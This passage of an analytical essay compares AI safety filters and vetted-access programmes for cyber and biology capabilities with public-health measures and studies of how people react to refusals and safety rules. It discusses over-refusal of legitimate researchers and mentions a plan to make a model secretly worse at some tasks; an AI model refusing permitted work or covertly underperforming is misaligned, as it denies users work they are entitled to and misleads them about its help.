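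The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. If 10% of users were minors and the system also mistook 5% of adults for minors, then among 1,000 users, 12 minors would get the adult version and 45 adults would get the teenage one. The adults have a reason to correct the mistake, but most of the minors do not, so OpenAI will hear mainly about adults mistaken for minors. If it responds only to complaints, it will tend to let more minors into the adult version.

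Correcting the mistake can also be risky for the adult. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. Age prediction puts far fewer documents at risk than a rule that every user must show one, because it requires proof only when a user's age is uncertain.

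### Privacy, delay and the power to exclude

Vetted users give up more privacy than ordinary ones because they have to prove their identity as well as accept Anthropic's default 30-day data retention. Under the planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers would keep their own data and, by default, do any human review of what the automated checks flag. This suits a bank with confidential records and honest managers, but is less reassuring if the organisation itself is the danger, as a military institute presenting its work as civilian might be.

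A two-day wait is short for a routine application, but a hospital in the middle of a ransomware attack can't wait that long for permission to analyse the malware. It needs to have applied beforehand, which small organisations are less likely to do. Biologists faced a much longer wait. Fable 5 launched in June, and in September Anthropic was still promising to open enrolment for scientists soon.

Independent researchers who write exploits to demonstrate flaws can never get Red Team Access, however good their record is. Researchers in poorer countries may also find it harder to meet the security requirements or pay for certificates. An October version of the rules for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly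 of military, intelligence or police agencies. These concerns are sensible, but they mean that an honest security firm may lose access because of its government's conduct.

Excluding foreign defenders can also harm the country that does it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that dozens of security experts and executives urged the US government to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic's models, because the restrictions slowed people trying to fix flaws before hackers found them. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, pointed out that weak infrastructure in allied countries also endangers the United States. He compared the controls with American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s, which the government later loosened.

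Vetting also gives power to whoever decides on access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic will decide again. For the most sensitive tier, the US government has a say in which organisations, including foreign ones, may use the best available AI to test their own power grids.

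OpenAI's reply is that it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants to replace case-by-case judgement with clear criteria and automated checks. Published criteria would make favouritism harder, but OpenAI would keep its power because it still writes them. They may also help impostors by showing them what evidence to prepare.

Anthropic says it wants to give defenders advanced tools as widely as it responsibly can, and that everyday secure programming needs no approval. Supporters of vetting can add that it takes nothing away from researchers who fail the checks, since they still have the public model, as they would without the programme. That is a good argument for such programmes, but it is weaker for someone who competes with approved researchers for grants or customers. There is also a risk that, once the largest institutions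 have exemptions, nobody with influence will keep pressing the company to improve the filter for everyone else.

### Defending the target

All these measures depend on knowing something about the user. Another approach is to make attacks fail no matter who attempts them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities and then fixed them. The fixes block attacks on those flaws whether the attacker uses Claude, another company's model or no AI. They don't require anyone to guess a user's intentions or cause any false refusals.

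The main purpose of Project Glasswing was to give the model to defenders first, so they could find their weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published about a week before the company launched Fable 5, said that Anthropic still knew of no safeguards strong enough for a general release. Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. OpenAI said in April that its own scanning tool, Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws.

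Someone still has to fix a flaw after it is found, and volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies depend on. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for patching such software. The credits pay for AI use, but not for the time volunteers spend checking the AI's suggestions. Users then have to install the fix. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

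In biology, the closest equivalent is screening DNA orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code usually has to buy pieces of DNA, and many suppliers check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Screening orders burdens far fewer people than a chatbot filter, because many more people ask about viruses than order genes. It also catches someone who learned the method from a textbook.

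But the screening has gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, used simple tricks to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. AI can also redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the one on the list. A team led by Microsoft scientists showed in *Science* in 2025 that such designs could get past screening software. The team and the software's makers then updated the tools, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so voluntary screening protects much less than a rule for every supplier would.

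Other biological defences work after an outbreak has begun. OpenAI supports some of them through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for developers and public health teams working on early detection, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. These defences also protect against natural diseases, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. But they are slow. Even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines were first authorised in the United States about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

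Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the general case for this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want governments to build it by reforming institutions. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, there may be time to strengthen defences before the worst dangers arrive.

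In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that safeguards inside a model can be the main defence against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords. The malicious link may not be in anything the model is given. Email filters and web browsers can check more of the attack, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there. Their argument is strong for phishing, where each attempt does limited damage and defenders learn from the ones that get through. It is much weaker for a pandemic, because the first failure could kill millions.

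Relying on slow institutional change is also risky, because organisations that are slow to use AI may be equally slow to install patches, fund disease surveillance or require DNA screening. A small group of attackers can skip procurement and adopt a new model on the day it comes out. Society therefore probably needs filters and vetted access while it builds resilience, at least for the most destructive uses.

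### Biology, cybersecurity and distress compared

The conditions that public health uses to choose between strategies point to different answers for different harms.

| Condition | Biological weapons | Cybersecurity | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm arises | Very few people, any of whom could harm millions | Many attackers, most of whom do limited damage | A small share of users, who mostly endanger themselves |
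| Prediction | Poor, because attackers hide and real research looks similar | Poor from one request, better from a pattern of activity | Moderate, because many users say how they feel, but the risk changes |
| Cost of covering everyone | Tiny for most people, heavy for biologists | Larger, because ordinary programming can trigger the filter | A more cautious chatbot for everyone |
| Cost of sorting people | High for each institution, but few need it | Moderate, and partly automatic | Low in money, but the software has to judge people's mental state |
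| Reaching the people at risk | They avoid contact | They avoid contact, though defenders come forward | They are already in the conversation |
| Defending the target | DNA screening works early, vaccines work late | Patches work quickly once people install them | Safer surroundings and outside help |

Biological weapons could do enormous harm and it is hard to predict who would use them, which favours a filter that covers everyone, with exemptions for the few researchers it hurts most. The case for making that filter as broad as the one that launched with Fable 5 is much weaker, because answering elementary questions adds little danger.

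Cybersecurity programmes can tolerate more vetting mistakes, because wrongly admitting one person is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and every legitimate user admitted is another defender. This favours the large programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic now run. Work on systems such as power grids is an exception because one successful attack could endanger many people, so Anthropic's separate tier for such work makes sense.

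Of the three, distress is the most like a problem in ordinary medicine. A user in a crisis may hide it, as patients do, but is rarely trying to defeat the system to harm someone else. A false alarm may lead only to a gentler answer and a helpline number, so a company can act on weak evidence, as long as it doesn't also call the police or a parent. Some of the best protection lies outside the chatbot. Smaller packs of painkillers, for example, can help even if the person has never talked to an AI system or the system missed every sign.

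## What makes people accept a measure that rarely helps them

Almost every safeguard inconveniences people who will never benefit from it, and it is easier to keep in place if those people accept it. Public health researchers have studied acceptance for decades, mostly through surveys. More recently, AI researchers have begun testing how people react when a chatbot refuses their requests.

### Who supports health policies

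*Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 200 studies of attitudes to policies on smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 105 studies that measured support for specific policies, 99 found a majority in favour of some form of intervention.

People generally preferred less intrusive policies. Warning labels and education campaigns consistently got more support than taxes, and 17 of 21 studies found little support for using prices to reduce drinking. The least intrusive policies are often the least effective.

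People also preferred rules that applied to other people. Support was highest among those who didn't smoke, drink or do whatever the policy was meant to discourage. Intrusive rules were more popular when they applied to businesses than to individuals, and measures to protect children were especially popular. Women and older people tended to be more willing to accept restrictions.

By these standards, people are likely to disagree about an AI weapons filter. It is intrusive because it restricts what users can do and they can't switch it off. But someone who never asks about viruses can see it as a rule for terrorists, while a virologist encounters it at work.

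Only ten of the review's 200 studies were experiments, more than half asked about policies that had not yet taken effect, and the search stopped in April 2011. A newer review, *Acceptability of policies targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity*, also reports that people are least willing to accept taxes and restrictions when these are new. It adds that confidence in a policy's effectiveness may raise acceptance later. *The Acceptability of Food Policies* reports that people also favour policies they consider fair, but notes that this may not explain their support, because calling a policy fair and calling it acceptable may be two ways of expressing the same opinion.

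### Support after a measure takes effect

Some measures become much more popular once people have lived with them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* surveyed smokers and non-smokers before France banned smoking in restaurants, and about one and five years after. *Influence of a University Tobacco-Free Policy* did something similar on a single campus. *Controversial policies* (van Wee, Annema and van Barneveld, 2023) collected before-and-after figures on charging drivers to use busy roads.

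| Measure | Whose opinion | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-free restaurants in France | Smokers | 53% | 77%, then 88% |
| Smoke-free restaurants in France | Non-smokers | 80% | 90%, then 94% |
| Tobacco-free university | Smokers | 42% | 58% |
| London congestion charge | Residents | 39% | 54% |
| Gothenburg congestion charge | Residents | 33% | 50% |
| Stockholm congestion charge | Residents | Under 30% | Nearly 70% |

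The size of the rise depends on when researchers start measuring. Another Stockholm comparison in the same collection began a few months before the charge and found a rise of only 11 percentage points, from 43% to 54%.

Such rises are common but far from certain. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places*, a 2023 review, found 12 studies that measured support before and after a smoking ban. Support rose significantly in six and did not change significantly in the other six. Only one of the 12 had a comparison site. There, support rose at a university that banned smoking and did not change at one with no new ban, which is better evidence that the ban itself changed people's minds. For alcohol, Diepeveen and colleagues found three studies, from Canada, the United States and Australia, in which support for the more intrusive controls fell over time.

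Before-and-after studies also leave out measures that never took effect. Edinburgh's voters rejected a congestion charge by about three to one in 2005, so nobody knows whether they would have come to like it.

### Why support rises

Visible benefits probably explain much of the change in opinion in Stockholm. The city tested its congestion charge from January to July 2006. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, the debate beforehand had made the public more hostile, but opinion shifted quickly when congestion fell sharply. Van Wee and colleagues cite research in which residents came to view the charge's effects on congestion, pollution and parking more favorably. Their travel costs had also risen less than they expected.

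Irish bar workers came to think better of the benefits of their country's workplace smoking ban, even though they also saw some of its drawbacks as greater than before. *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* questioned 220 of them. Before the ban, three-quarters thought that it would make bars more comfortable and that workers' health required it. Afterwards, more than 90% thought so. But they also became more likely to agree that the ban kept customers away and made smokers smoke more at home.

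People may also stop opposing a rule because they think they can't change it. Stockholm provides a rare test of this because its trial of the congestion charge had ended before the city held a referendum in September 2006. Voters could have kept the charge from returning by voting no, but a narrow majority voted to bring it back. Resignation can't explain that result, although it may have contributed to the later rise in support to about 70% by 2011.

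People may also get used to a rule. French smokers' support grew by another 10 points between the first and second surveys after the ban, when the air in restaurants had presumably already improved. The rise probably didn't come from smokers quitting and leaving the group, because those who quit were probably among the ban's supporters, and losing them should have lowered support.

The university smokers' answers are harder to interpret. More of them supported the ban after a year, but the share who thought it had created a healthy environment stayed at just over 60%. The share who thought it had harmed the surrounding neighbourhood rose from 59% to 83%. This looks more like adaptation or resignation than gratitude, though the second survey reached fewer smokers (129, down from 202) and who answered may explain some of the change. The share who wanted exceptions also rose, from 36% to 66%.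 A biologist could likewise accept the need for a weapons filter and still want an exemption from it.

A weapons filter can't win people over the way the Stockholm charge did, because nobody can see the attacks it prevents. Users may still find that it gets in their way less than they feared, especially if the company keeps improving it. But if support rises mainly because people can see the benefit, companies shouldn't expect it to rise among their users as it did among French smokers.

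### Trust and fair procedure

Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013. Jagers, Matti and Nordblom (2019), in *The evolution of public policy attitudes*, surveyed the same people through three phases of its introduction. They found that support depended on how legitimate people considered the politicians and the political process, and that legitimacy in an earlier phase still affected support later. A badly handled introduction can therefore keep reducing support after the rule is running smoothly. In a 2014 referendum, 57% of Gothenburg's voters opposed the charge, but the vote was advisory and politicians kept the charge.

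This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but cause and effect could still run both ways, because disliking a charge may make people think less of the politicians behind it.

Randomised trials of police roadside checks avoid this problem. Random breath tests also resemble an AI filter, since the police stop many drivers and nearly all are sober. In a trial in Queensland, Australia, published by Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues in 2013, officers followed a script at 30 of 60 roadside operations. They explained the reason for the test, told drivers they had been chosen at random, invited their views and thanked them. Those drivers rated the encounter as fairer and were more satisfied with the police than drivers who got the usual brief test. However, only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire.

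The Scottish police then tried a similar approach, but Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford found that it did not improve drivers' general trust in the police. These drivers were also less satisfied with the encounter than drivers whom officers treated as usual. A script is an unreliable way to treat people fairly, though fair treatment may well matter to them.

### Reasons and appeals

Explanations usually help people accept a measure. John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt combined 54 samples in a 2003 meta-analysis, mostly from research on organisations, and found that people considered decisions fairer and reacted better when they got an explanation. Excuses, which tell people that the decision-maker had little choice, worked better than justifications, which tell them that the decision served a good purpose. A company that says it blocks a harmless question to prevent terrorism is offering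 a justification, the less effective kind of explanation. It could honestly offer an excuse if a government had ordered the restriction.

The evidence on appeals is more disappointing. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) ran an online experiment in which people faced an unfavourable decision by a social media company's automated moderation system. Some were given one of several ways to appeal, and others had none. None of the appeal designs made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control. Many who appealed disputed the rules or the use of automation as well as the decision.

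Appeals are still worth offering because they can correct mistakes. But adding an appeal form without fixing the filter probably won't make users feel better about being blocked.

### How users react to refusals

The wording of a refusal strongly affects how people feel about it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,840 sets of ratings from 480 Americans who were shown pairs of questions and chatbot answers. Each participant played someone with a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. The table gives the average ratings implied by the study's results, on scales from 1 to 7.

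| Chatbot's response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Vague, general answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Giving a reason for refusing recovered less than a quarter of the satisfaction lost to a flat refusal, while giving a vague answer recovered more than half. Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer, which they call "partial compliance", because it keeps users happier without giving them anything they could act on.

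The problem with this recommendation is that, in the study, the chatbot gave a vague answer that looked cooperative, without saying that it was holding something back. Participants rated this answer as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons (4.4 against 4.3). People may therefore have liked the vague answer partly because they didn't notice that the chatbot had withheld anything. Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 secretly worse at helping to build competing models relied on the same kind of concealment. A company could give general information and say what it has left out, but the study didn't test that.

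The study may also exaggerate the harm refusals do. Its questions included ones about how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet, and a refusal to answer those would annoy almost anyone. The participants were role-playing, so they didn't need the answers.

Fallback, where a weaker model answers instead, differs somewhat from all of these responses. If the weaker model's answer is good, users will probably mind fallback less than any refusal, but a researcher who needs the stronger model may mind it at least as much.

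### When explanations stop working

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how more frequent refusals affect satisfaction. They gave 599 Americans 18 questions with an AI system's responses. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without a short explanation. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

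| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction without an explanation | Satisfaction with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanations clearly helped when refusals were rare. When refusals were more common, the improvement was much smaller and could have been chance. The explanations were about missing or conflicting information, not danger, so a safety explanation might work differently. If the pattern holds, explanations will help least the people whom filters block most often. The vaccine researcher in the earlier example, whose requests the filter blocks 80% of the time, would soon tire of reading them, while an ordinary user of a filter that flags 1 request in 2,000 will rarely need one.

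Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot should have refused. Refusing some questions did not lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

Even so, participants' overall rating of the system did not differ significantly between the five groups. People can dislike each refusal and still think well of the product. But participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the systems that refused about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale.

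*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on 53 surveys and 16 interviews with users and mental health professionals, cites earlier evidence that refusals can leave vulnerable people feeling abandoned. A satisfaction rating for a single answer would capture little of that feeling.

### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public collections of chatbot conversations to compare how often users sent another message after the model refused a request and after it answered a nearly identical one. The comparison was possible because AI models choose their words with some randomness, so the same model will sometimes refuse such a request and sometimes answer it.

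In seven of the 13 comparisons that were precise enough to use, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 17.4 points, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. Wording also seemed to matter. With another version of GPT-4, short refusals lowered the share by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, though the method was not designed to isolate the effect of length.

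Adjusting for the kind of request makes a big difference. Users of Koala-13b, an openly available model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared similar requests. People who ask risky questions tend to have shorter conversations whatever the answer. This casts doubt on simpler comparisons, such as one by Stefan Pasch that Kireyev recounts. In about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for other answers.

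Losing a user isn't always bad, because Kireyev studied only requests that a moderation system gave at least a slight risk score, and some of the users who left may have wanted something harmful. Some users who stay are still dissatisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The models are also old, and users of these research sites were not typical customers.

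### Opinion surveys on AI safety rules

Americans strongly favour safety rules for AI when asked as citizens. In a 2025 Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

If filters turned people against regulation, the heaviest AI users should oppose it most. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough check. In June and July 2026, the center asked 1,320 American adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

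| Use of AI in the past month | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy users were a little less likely to want more regulation, but they were also the least likely to say there was too much. This is only weak evidence about filters, because people who found the filters unbearable may have become light users, and "regulation" also covers jobs, privacy and many other issues.

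The wording of a poll question can change the result considerably. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the question offered safety standards as an alternative. The choice of question matters too. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll by a group that campaigns for free expression, found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 72% were concerned about the government regulating it.

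### Supporting a rule and resenting a refusal

People probably support as citizens some measures that annoy them as users. In other fields, more than half of French smokers supported smoke-free restaurants before the ban, and the epidemiologist in John's story praised population strategies but complained when the police fined a friend for speeding.

The two attitudes needn't conflict, since people can support a policy as a whole and still dislike having one of their own questions blocked. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment likewise disliked refusals but didn't rate the system lower for them. The polls also ask about rules for AI companies, and Diepeveen and colleagues found that people accept intrusive rules more readily when the rules apply to businesses. Respondents may not realise that a rule for a company can lead it to filter their own questions.

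None of these surveys asked the same people about both. Gallup's question did not name any particular rule, and it gave slower AI development as the drawback of safety, which most people would not notice today. A better survey would describe a filter that wrongly blocks 1 request in 2,000 overall but most requests from biologists, and ask whether people would keep it. It should ask biologists separately, because a large majority of the public could support the filter while almost never being affected by it.

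### Rules that a company makes alone

Some of these findings should apply to any organisation. Without holding a vote, a company can give reasons, avoid needless refusals and treat people politely. It can also choose the least intrusive safeguard that works and show users that its filter is improving.

Companies have a harder time gaining trust. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 people, found that 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly for the companies' benefit, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. In the Gallup survey, just 16% thought each company should be allowed to make its own rules. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%.

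Many people in these polls were also open to rules made outside government. In the Gallup survey, 53% thought companies should work together on shared rules, almost the same as the 54% who wanted the government to write them. And 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. Verasight found that 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. A company could therefore gain some trust by submitting its filters to outside testing and publishing the error rates, including unfavorable ones.

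Government authority also isn't enough to win acceptance without fair procedure. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger. Users who lost access had no public reasons to assess and no obvious way to appeal.

The rise in support after a measure takes effect may be the finding that applies least well to AI safeguards. Researchers can track how smokers' and drivers' opinions of a law change because those people can't easily leave the country to avoid it, but chatbot users can switch to another company. If the most frustrated users leave, the share of remaining users who support the safeguards will rise even if nobody has changed their mind. To find out whether people are coming to accept its safeguards, a company would have to survey the same users over time, including those who have left.

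Stockholm's residents saw the results of a trial and then voted, and a company can't offer that either. It could run a trial, publish the results, and promise to narrow the filter if an independent panel found that it blocked too much, but the company would still have chosen the panel. A vote among users alone would leave out most of the people a weapons filter protects.

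## How backlash starts and what it changes

People sometimes resist a safeguard because it takes away a choice, even when it barely inconveniences them. Psychologists call this urge *reactance*, a term Jack Brehm introduced in 1966. When a rule or an insistent message threatens a freedom people believe they have, they want to restore it, perhaps by doing what was forbidden or by attacking whoever forbade it. According to *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*, researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts. A more comfortable seat belt may satisfy a driver who dislikes how the belt feels, but not one who objects to any rule that makes belts compulsory.

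People who resist a safeguard can complain, evade it, leave for another product, or get it repealed. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving *exit* and complaining *voice*. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) applies this distinction to a protest by chatbot users.

A company can use complaints to improve its filter. When users evade the filter instead, they remove the protection one person at a time, and nobody may notice. A user who leaves may end up with a less careful company's model. Repealing the safeguard removes it for everyone, including people who never objected to it.

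### The car that would not start

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. Among drivers of cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years, 9–16% wore only a lap belt and 1–6% wore both lap and shoulder belts. Education campaigns had made little difference. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to have air bags, but technical and political problems delayed them. As a stopgap, the agency required new cars from August 1973 to have an *ignition interlock*, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

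The Transportation Research Board's 2004 review, *Buckling Up*, found that NHTSA had funded only one study beforehand, using rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with an interlock and about 50% in cars with only a buzzer and light, a difference that could have been due to chance. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

On the road, the interlock at first worked much better than that study suggested. In a 1975 survey of six urban areas, 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer and light. A later survey of 19 cities found rates of 67% and 28%. But belt use in the 1974 cars then fell as owners disconnected the interlock or bypassed it.

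Supporters could point out that belts cut a car driver's risk of dying in a crash by nearly half, and that persuasion had failed. Opponents found the device intrusive. A driver couldn't idle the engine or move the car a few yards without a belt, and a heavy bag or a dog on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Many people also doubted that belts made them safer, and in a 1978 survey many non-users still thought belts posed serious safety problems.

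According to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon had the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal fired. In 1974, Congress ended the requirement and prohibited NHTSA from requiring any future interlock or any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The short chime that replaced the interlock made almost no difference to belt use. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the chime wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

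The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported a later NHTSA survey in which overall belt use was about 20%, down from 25% three years earlier. The number of lives lost is harder to estimate. The Transportation Research Board cites a 2002 estimate that each percentage point of belt use saves 250 lives a year. At that rate, interlocks in every car would have saved nearly 8,000 lives a year if they had kept belt use 31 points higher. The actual loss from repeal was smaller, because most cars on the road had never had an interlock and many owners were disconnecting theirs.

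Complying took each driver a few seconds per trip, and nothing about the rule was secret, so the anger most likely came from the loss of choice. Marist Poll adds that NHTSA partly blamed the backlash on low belt use, which it put at only 11–14% at the time. The rule therefore required most buyers of new cars to change a habit. It also affected drivers every time they started the car, whereas most users of an AI system rarely trigger its filters.

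Americans later accepted a less rigid rule. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts, and by 1992 most states had one. Belt use rose from 14% to 62% over those years. Drivers could still go unbelted and risk a fine, and by then more people believed that belts worked. The design of an interlock also affects how people react. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports a more recent study in which about 80% of participants would accept a device that locked the gearshift, but only 32% favoured one that locked the ignition.

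### Motorcycle helmets

The dispute over motorcycle helmets was different because riders objected to laws that had been in force for years. Under a 1966 law, the US government could withhold highway safety money from states that didn't require helmets. By 1975 every state except California required them, according to *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States*. Riders' organisations argued in court that the laws violated their constitutional freedom to look after their own safety. The Senate voted to end the financial penalty in December 1975, and Congress ended it the next year. By 1980 more than half the states had repealed or weakened their helmet laws.

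Motorcyclist deaths rose from about 3,300 in 1976 to about 4,900 in 1979, while the number of registered motorcycles rose by only about a tenth. In a 1980 study, Geoffrey Watson, Paul Zador and Alan Wilks compared states that repealed their helmet laws with states that did not, and estimated that repeal typically led to almost 40% more deaths.

In 2003, Pennsylvania repealed its 35-year-old motorcycle helmet law for riders aged 21 or over who had enough experience or safety training. In Rose's terms, the state replaced a population strategy with a high-risk strategy, keeping the rule for young and inexperienced riders. *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law* (Cherry, 2010) describes a debate in which supporters of repeal appealed to individual rights, while opponents appealed to public health and the evidence on safety.

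Kristen Mertz and Harold Weiss compared the two years before Pennsylvania's repeal with the two years after it. Helmet use among riders in reported crashes fell from 82% to 58%, and deaths from head injuries rose by 66%. Deaths from other injuries rose by 25%, probably because more people were riding. If head-injury deaths would otherwise have risen by 25% too, the repeal increased them by about a third.

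A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet mainly endangers himself, although other people may pay for his hospital care and his family may lose his income. The argument from freedom is therefore much stronger against helmet laws than against a weapons filter. Riders won repeal even though researchers could count the deaths that helmets prevented. Evidence that a safeguard works doesn't protect it if a small, organised group feels the restriction every day and the people it saves don't know that it saved them.

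The number of people a rule affects also matters. In *Paternalism in Historical Context*, Weston (2023) studied British debates about helmets and seat belts from the 1950s to the early 1980s. The accusation of paternalism did more damage to the proposed seat-belt law than to the helmet law, partly because of who would have to obey it. Weston thinks ten years of regular debate helped the belt law by making it seem inevitable. American drivers had no similar period of debate before the interlock.

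### Did vaccine mandates backfire?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments tried many kinds of compulsion, and researchers disagree about the results. Some measured vaccinations, while others measured how people felt about being forced.

The strongest evidence that pressure raised vaccination comes from COVID certificates, which people in several European countries had to show to enter places such as restaurants. A certificate could prove vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test, so people had an alternative to the vaccine. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* (Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of people who took a first dose with a modelled estimate of how many would have done so without certificates. It also reports estimates by two other teams, which used different methods and shorter periods.

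| Estimate | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliu-Barton and colleagues, to the end of 2021 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Mills and Rüttenauer, to 40 days after the rule took effect | 12.8 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Karaivanov and colleagues, to the end of October 2021 | 8 | 4.7 | 12.1 |

The figures are percentage points of the whole population. All nine are positive, although Mills and Rüttenauer's German estimate could be due to chance. Oliu-Barton and colleagues caution that their method doesn't establish cause directly, but they estimate that the extra vaccinations prevented about 4,000 deaths in France by the end of 2021.

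Other mandates raised vaccination less. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* found that American state mandates increased the share of health workers who were vaccinated by about 3 to 6 percentage points, from 84–88%. In nine American cities that required vaccination to enter indoor venues, researchers found no consistent effect, according to Pharmacy Times' *US vaccine mandates during COVID-19 did not raise vaccination rates*. Vaccination was already high in those cities, and many of the unvaccinated were firmly opposed. They could also avoid a city's rule by eating in a neighboring city, which the Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* notes is easier than going to another country to avoid a national one. New York City dismissed 1,430 city workers who refused to comply with its mandate.

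Mandates for whole populations have a weaker record than certificates. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* covered eight countries and found that daily vaccinations rose in all of them after certificates were introduced. Mandates had mixed effects, and in Austria daily vaccinations kept falling after the mandate. Austria later withdrew it as public opinion became more polarised, according to *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue*.

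Experiments on reactance appear to conflict. In *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (2021), Albarracin, Jung and colleagues asked 606 Americans to imagine that their employer either required vaccination against a new disease or left the choice to them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average intention to get vaccinated was 3.59 with the requirement and 3.36 without it. The difference was about the same among people generally prone to reactance.

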